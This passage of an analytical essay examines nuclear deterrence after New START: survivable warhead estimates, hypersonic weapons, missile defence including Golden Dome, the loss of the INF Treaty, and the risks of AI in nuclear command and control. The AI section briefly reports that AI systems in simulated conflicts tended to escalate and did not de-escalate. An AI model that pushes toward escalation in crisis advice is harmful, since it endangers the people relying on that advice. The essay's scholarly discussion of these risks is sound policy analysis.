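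The Pentagon says a human will always be in the loop. But according to Futurism, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico in 2025 that, as far as his organisation could tell, the Pentagon had no standing guidance on whether and how to use AI in nuclear command and control.

Herbert Lin, a cyber policy specialist at Stanford, draws distinctions in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) that are missing from Cimbala's brief warning. Lin sees potential benefits in using AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to help plan operations. These uses are easier to supervise than attack warning, because engineers can inspect a part before they replace it and planners can discuss a draft for weeks. He wants people to keep meaningful control over nuclear decisions, and governments to judge the risks of AI in light of a country's whole nuclear posture.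 By that standard, the same warning software is more dangerous in a country that relies on launch on warning than in one that can wait.

Lin also gives a technical reason to take Cimbala's fear seriously. People generally cannot understand the inner workings of advanced machine-learning systems. An officer who doubts a human analyst can ask how she reached her conclusion, but may get no reliable answer from a machine.

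Lin expects international limits on AI to be hard to verify. Satellites cannot show what software a command centre is running, and a government could change that software after inspectors had left. No nuclear power is likely to open its command network to a rival anyway. Cimbala's doubts about cyber arms control apply equally to limits on AI.

Other analysts think such caution could go too far. In a 2024 article for the Center for a New American Security, Depp and Scharre argued that AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war if it improved early warning and made retaliatory forces more resilient. They shared Cimbala's concern about deference to AI, known as automation bias, but thought good design could avoid it. Cimbala would probably accept AI as an aid to warning crews, since he values it for intelligence work, but he objects to handing the crews' job over to it.

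The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026) argues for using large language models to study how a crisis might escalate. This would keep AI away from launch decisions, but planners could still adopt its mistakes. Jacquelyn Schneider, one of the researchers behind the war game on hacked nuclear networks, has tested how AI systems behave in simulated conflicts. She told Politico in 2025 that it was "almost like the AI understands escalation, but not de-escalation", and did not know why. Newer models may behave differently.

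If such a model has learned mostly from American writing on strategy, it might predict what an American would do in the position of Russia's leaders, rather than what those leaders would do. *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026) examines the problem that countries do not all reason about deterrence in the same way. Cimbala had quoted a similar warning from the strategist Keith Payne, who wrote that opponents often surprise us, even when they are rational, because we do not understand their values and goals.

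Cimbala's strongest support comes from Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he argues that nuclear states are less likely to adopt AI in dangerous ways if they are confident in their second-strike capability. A state that fears for its forces has more reason to let machines speed up its response. Lowther and McGiffin made their proposal because of such a fear, and in Schneider's war game, players with vulnerable networks tended to delegate or automate launch decisions. Horowitz cautions that it is still early to judge. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), notes that the United States, Russia and China are all seeking to upgrade their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. If Horowitz is right, governments that believe they have such gaps are the most likely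 to automate too much.

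## Would limited nuclear forces still deter despite hypersonic weapons and missile defences?

Cimbala's calculations suggest that nuclear forces at New START levels would allow either the United States or Russia to retaliate after a first strike by the other, whatever gaps their governments see in their deterrents. Hypersonic weapons and better missile defences could both weaken that conclusion.

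### Hypersonic weapons

Some hypersonic weapons are glide vehicles, which a rocket releases to glide towards their targets. Others are cruise missiles with their own engines. Ordinary ballistic missiles also fly at more than five times the speed of sound, but a glide vehicle flies lower and can turn on the way, so it is harder to track and intercept.

Cimbala and Lowther fear that leaders with only minutes of warning might attack first, a concern that applies best to Europe, where Russian bases are close to their targets. In their 2024 article on NATO, they note that Britain and France have small arsenals and that a first strike could eliminate NATO's own nuclear forces, which rely on aircraft. A president or prime minister might want to use such weapons before losing them. Cimbala and Lowther think NATO would be very unlikely to use its aircraft this way, because its members would have to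 agree first.

The argument is weaker for an attack across the Arctic. An intercontinental ballistic missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and a glide vehicle would not be much faster over the same distance. Satellites would still detect the launch. Leaders would mainly lose time to confirm the attack, because ground radars would pick up a low-flying glider later and its target would be harder to predict. Even a complete surprise attack would miss the submarines at sea.

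*Technology Acquisition and Arms Control* (2022) makes the related argument that hypersonic weapons are expensive and offer little to already dominant countries, while their spread could make war more likely by speeding up nuclear decisions. This counts against Cimbala and Lowther's advice that NATO should acquire its own. They hope such weapons would make Russia hesitate to attack NATO air bases. But Russian leaders would also have less time to check a warning, and a false alarm in Moscow would be as dangerous to NATO as one in Washington.

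### Why Cimbala trusts punishment more than denial

To stop a long-range missile, a defender has to detect the launch, work out what is coming and hit it within about 20 minutes. Cimbala and Lowther point out in *Strategic Missile Defense and Nuclear Arms Control* (2024) that the attacker's task is much easier, because only a small percentage of its warheads need to get through. They expected neither the United States nor Russia to be able to nullify most of the other's deterrent within a decade. The Patriot system has improved in combat against shorter-range missiles, but missile defence tests in general have a mixed record.

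They still see uses for defences. A modest system might stop a few missiles from a hostile smaller state. Defences around missile silos could also force an attacker to use more missiles in a first strike. Soviet leaders once feared that they would need four missiles instead of two to destroy each American one. Such a defence protects the means of retaliation, so it can strengthen deterrence without shielding cities.

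Beyond a certain point, though, defences could help an attacker. Cimbala and Lowther give the example of interceptors in space that could also destroy the other side's warning and communications satellites just before a first strike. An opponent who expected this might deploy weapons to attack the interceptors, or switch to cruise missiles and manoeuvring warheads that could evade them.

Putin has described Russia's hypersonic weapons as an answer to America's 2002 withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had limited missile defences. On this view, hypersonic weapons can restore stability by ensuring that retaliation gets through. The argument is sound for a glide vehicle whose launcher can survive a first strike. But if the launcher is vulnerable, or close enough to its target to be useful in a surprise attack, the glide vehicle gives one side or the other a reason to fire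 early.

Cimbala thinks Russia overstates the danger from American missile defences. In *The INF Treaty and New START* (Cimbala, 2019), he pointed out that Putin boasts of weapons that can beat any defence while treating American defences as a grave threat. He suspected that Putin found the American defences useful as a bargaining chip and as evidence that the West was encircling Russia. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general who has written widely on arms control, also thinks the threat is exaggerated.

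Russian planners also fear that the United States might combine missile defences with long-range conventional missiles and cyber attacks to disarm Russia. Cimbala replied that this could not work, because Russia would launch its nuclear missiles as soon as it detected a massive attack, without waiting to learn whether the incoming warheads were nuclear. This reassurance is awkward because it depends on launch on warning, which he elsewhere considers a likely route to accidental war.

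### How many warheads would survive?

In their 2023 article on arms control, Cimbala and Lowther adapted the Arriving Weapons Sensitivity Model, which the American analyst James Scouras designed. They began with several possible forces for each country within New START's limits. One was the triad of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The others left out one or two of these, and the simplest were an American force that had only submarine-launched missiles and a Russian force that had only land-based missiles.

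Cimbala and Lowther then estimated how many warheads each force could fire back under four conditions. The force might be on day-to-day alert, its normal peacetime readiness, or on generated alert, with more submarines at sea and bombers readied during a crisis. In either state, its leaders might launch on warning or ride out the attack. They concluded that enough warheads should survive in every case.

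That article gives no warhead totals, but Cimbala had published some from the same model in 2019. For forces of up to 1,550 warheads, his results include these:

| Force | Generated alert, launch on warning | Generated alert, ride out | Day-to-day alert, launch on warning | Day-to-day alert, ride out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US triad, as planned in 2017 | 1,282 | 887 | 948 | 603 |
| US without land-based missiles | 1,219 | 1,148 | 788 | 766 |
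| Russian triad | 1,303 | 885 | 1,080 | 693 |
| Russian land-based missiles only | 1,352 | 501 | 1,352 | 501 |

The lowest totals were 530 for the United States, with a triad that had only ten missile submarines, and 495 for Russia, with a force that had no submarines. Cimbala also tested forces of up to 1,000 warheads, and the lowest totals fell to 387 for the United States and 226 for Russia. Any of these totals would be enough to destroy the attacker's largest cities.

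Cimbala took the results as evidence of crisis stability as well as deterrence, but they support deterrence better. An American force on generated alert and without land-based missiles would lose only 71 warheads by riding out an attack, while a Russian force of only land-based missiles would lose 851. The Russian commanders could still retaliate with 501, but they would be under great pressure to launch before the incoming warheads landed. Even the Russian triad would lose 418. He considered it "highly unlikely" that either government would wait, because military advisers would urge the head of state to use the missiles in silos before losing them.

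Cimbala doesn't list the survival rates he assumed, but readers can work some of them out from his totals. These imply that about 54 per cent of each country's submarine warheads are available for retaliation on day-to-day alert. Russia has generally kept a smaller share of its submarines at sea than the United States, so the Russian totals may be too high.

Cimbala and Lowther caution that the warheads that survive on day-to-day alert may be too few for a government that wants to choose among many targets, or to hold some back in the hope of limiting the war. Retaliation also requires a command network that still works after a nuclear attack, and people who keep doing their jobs when their country has been devastated. Cimbala and Lowther call these "optimistic assumptions". The calculation also assumes that Russia stays within New START's limits, and they warned in 2023 that Russia might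 already have begun to exceed them.

### What a strong missile defence would change

None of Cimbala's 2019 tables includes missile defences. Instead, he asked whether either country would really want a system that could stop 80 per cent of the other's retaliation.

The following example uses invented rates, not Cimbala's data. Suppose a country has 1,550 warheads, 30 per cent survive a first strike, and 80 per cent of the survivors work. It can then retaliate with 372. A defence that stops 20 per cent of them lets about 298 through, and one that stops 80 per cent lets about 74 through. Even 74 warheads would cause an unprecedented catastrophe, so the threat of punishment remains.

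But the defence also gives an advantage to whoever strikes first. If the same country attacked with all 1,550 warheads and 80 per cent worked, 248 would get past the stronger defence. Its opponent could reduce that to 74 by striking first. Both governments could calculate this, so the one without the defence would have reason to fear an attack.

Cimbala worried most about how leaders would think about such numbers. He argued that deterrence is strongest when everyone believes nuclear war would be suicidal. If defences made some outcomes look tolerable, leaders might believe in "winning ugly". He acknowledged the objection that uncertainty can be useful in bargaining, but replied that leaders can bargain safely only if they have no doubt about what a nuclear war would do.

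A strong defence would also make deep cuts riskier. If it stopped 80 per cent of the warheads in Cimbala's lowest Russian totals, 99 would get through from the larger force and 45 from the smaller one. His finding that 1,000 warheads are enough therefore depends on defences staying weak.

### Golden Dome

Donald Trump wants to build Golden Dome, a layered missile defence for the United States. According to The Moscow Times (2025), he hopes that a reliable defence would let the country depend less on nuclear weapons. Supporters also see Golden Dome as a response to years of Russian and Chinese expansion. *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the United States should base its security on superiority instead of hoping that its rivals will stop expanding.

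Deaile, in *Missile Defense Reimagined*, comes closer to Cimbala's view. He thinks the system may offer limited protection against smaller hostile states but could undermine the mutual vulnerability that deterrence between major powers depends on. The title of the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) suggests fairly limited aims. Decapitation means killing a country's leaders before they can order retaliation, so a defence against it could strengthen second-strike capability. But Russian planners have to consider what the system might become as well as Washington's stated purpose for it.

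So far, Cimbala and Lowther's forecast that no effective missile shield would appear within a decade seems likely to hold. In August 2026 the general in charge of Golden Dome warned that it would not be built unless Congress made funding a priority (Novelly, 2026). Three months later, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut deeply into Trump's $17 billion request for the programme in a draft bill (Lawrence, 2026).

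A missile defence can provoke an arms race long before it works. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome* reasonably argues that Russia and China have no need to react yet, because the system can't affect the strategic balance in the near term. But Russia was already building weapons to get around American defences. *We Might Regret Golden Dome's Greatest Ambition* (Facini and Stewart, 2025) describes Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as one of several systems built for this purpose. Putin announced a successful test of it in October 2025. Russia started work on the missile years before Trump proposed Golden Dome, so the plan did not cause it, but it is the kind of countermeasure that Cimbala and Lowther expected.

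### The loss of the INF Treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, both nuclear and conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty with a new cruise missile and announced in 2019 that it would withdraw. Cimbala warned that year that the treaty's end would bring back the short flight times that made such missiles alarming in the 1980s.

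Cimbala imagines a war that begins with Russian infiltration of Estonia or Latvia. NATO strikes Russian reinforcements as they cross the border, and Russia sets off a nuclear burst to knock out electronics across the battlefield. Both sides then put their nuclear forces on higher alert. If medium-range missiles were in Europe, commanders on each side would want to destroy the other's missiles early, and Russian leaders might feel they had to use theirs or lose them.

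Cimbala overstated one part of this when he wrote that the launchers would be in known, easily detected places. Many missiles of this kind are mobile and could disperse in a crisis. But dispersing them might look like preparation for an attack, so mobility doesn't remove the danger.

He also thought the treaty served American interests, because Russia can put such missiles on its own territory while the United States needs an ally willing to host them. As a compromise, he suggested allowing conventional missiles and banning nuclear ones, with inspections to tell them apart. No such agreement followed, and Russia's nuclear-capable Oreshnik is a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had prohibited.

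He also feared that New START would collapse next, perhaps as early as 2021. It collapsed later, and the war in Ukraine was a major reason.

In their joint article on NATO, Cimbala and Lowther take a different view of medium-range missiles. They credit NATO's deployments in the 1980s with pushing the Soviet Union towards nuclear reductions, and they recommend a similar show of strength today. A treaty did follow the deployments, but the US and Soviet governments were also negotiating at the time.

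### What Cimbala wants from arms control

In 2023 Cimbala and Lowther wanted negotiators to treat New START as a baseline, not necessarily the final goal. They saw the war in Ukraine as the first obstacle. Any settlement would leave some parties resentful, and only stable governments could carry it out, so they cautioned NATO against assuming that turmoil in Moscow would benefit the alliance.

They expected China to avoid negotiations until it had built up its forces, and to resist the inspections and data exchanges that Washington and Moscow had grown used to. China would also want missiles that could get past American defences, which makes Golden Dome another obstacle to the three-way deal Trump says he wants. The Pentagon has estimated China will have about 1,500 warheads by 2035.

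New missiles and defences complicate arms control talks, and so do space and cyber weapons, which are difficult to count. A satellite that can approach another to repair it can also destroy it, and the United States, Russia and China are all testing such craft. In 2019 Cimbala suggested keep-out zones around satellites and a promise not to be the first to use cyber weapons in a crisis, though he admitted that the promise would be hard to verify.

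The last obstacle is that Washington and Moscow may understand escalation differently. Cimbala and Lowther cite estimates of 2,000 to 6,000 Russian shorter-range nuclear weapons, compared with 100 to 200 American bombs assigned to NATO. An American president might intend a limited strike as a message to stop, but Russian leaders might not take it that way.

Two months after New START expired, Cimbala set out more modest proposals in Global Security Review's *Beyond New START* (2026). He considered a comprehensive new treaty unlikely in the near term. In the meantime, the two governments could make parallel promises to keep to the old limits, restore contacts between their armed forces, and reach small agreements, such as on notice of major exercises. They could also draw China and other nuclear states into wider talks about risk.

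Cimbala's parallel promises would have been the easiest step, but Washington had already let Putin's similar offer lapse, as Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*. The dialogue promised at Shenzhen comes close to the wider talks Cimbala wanted, but no negotiations have followed. Writing for the Arms Control Association in December, Kimball proposed that all three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no warheads to existing missiles. His proposal goes further than Cimbala's but works in much the same way.

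Some analysts think the United States should not promise restraint at all. Kroenig and Rosenstein (2025), in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, argue that it needs more deployed warheads to deter Russia and China at the same time. Cimbala's tables cover only a war between the United States and Russia, so they can't settle whether it does. In his worst case, the 530 American warheads left after a Russian attack would also have to deter China. They could still destroy Chinese cities, but they might be too few to destroy China's missile silos as well.
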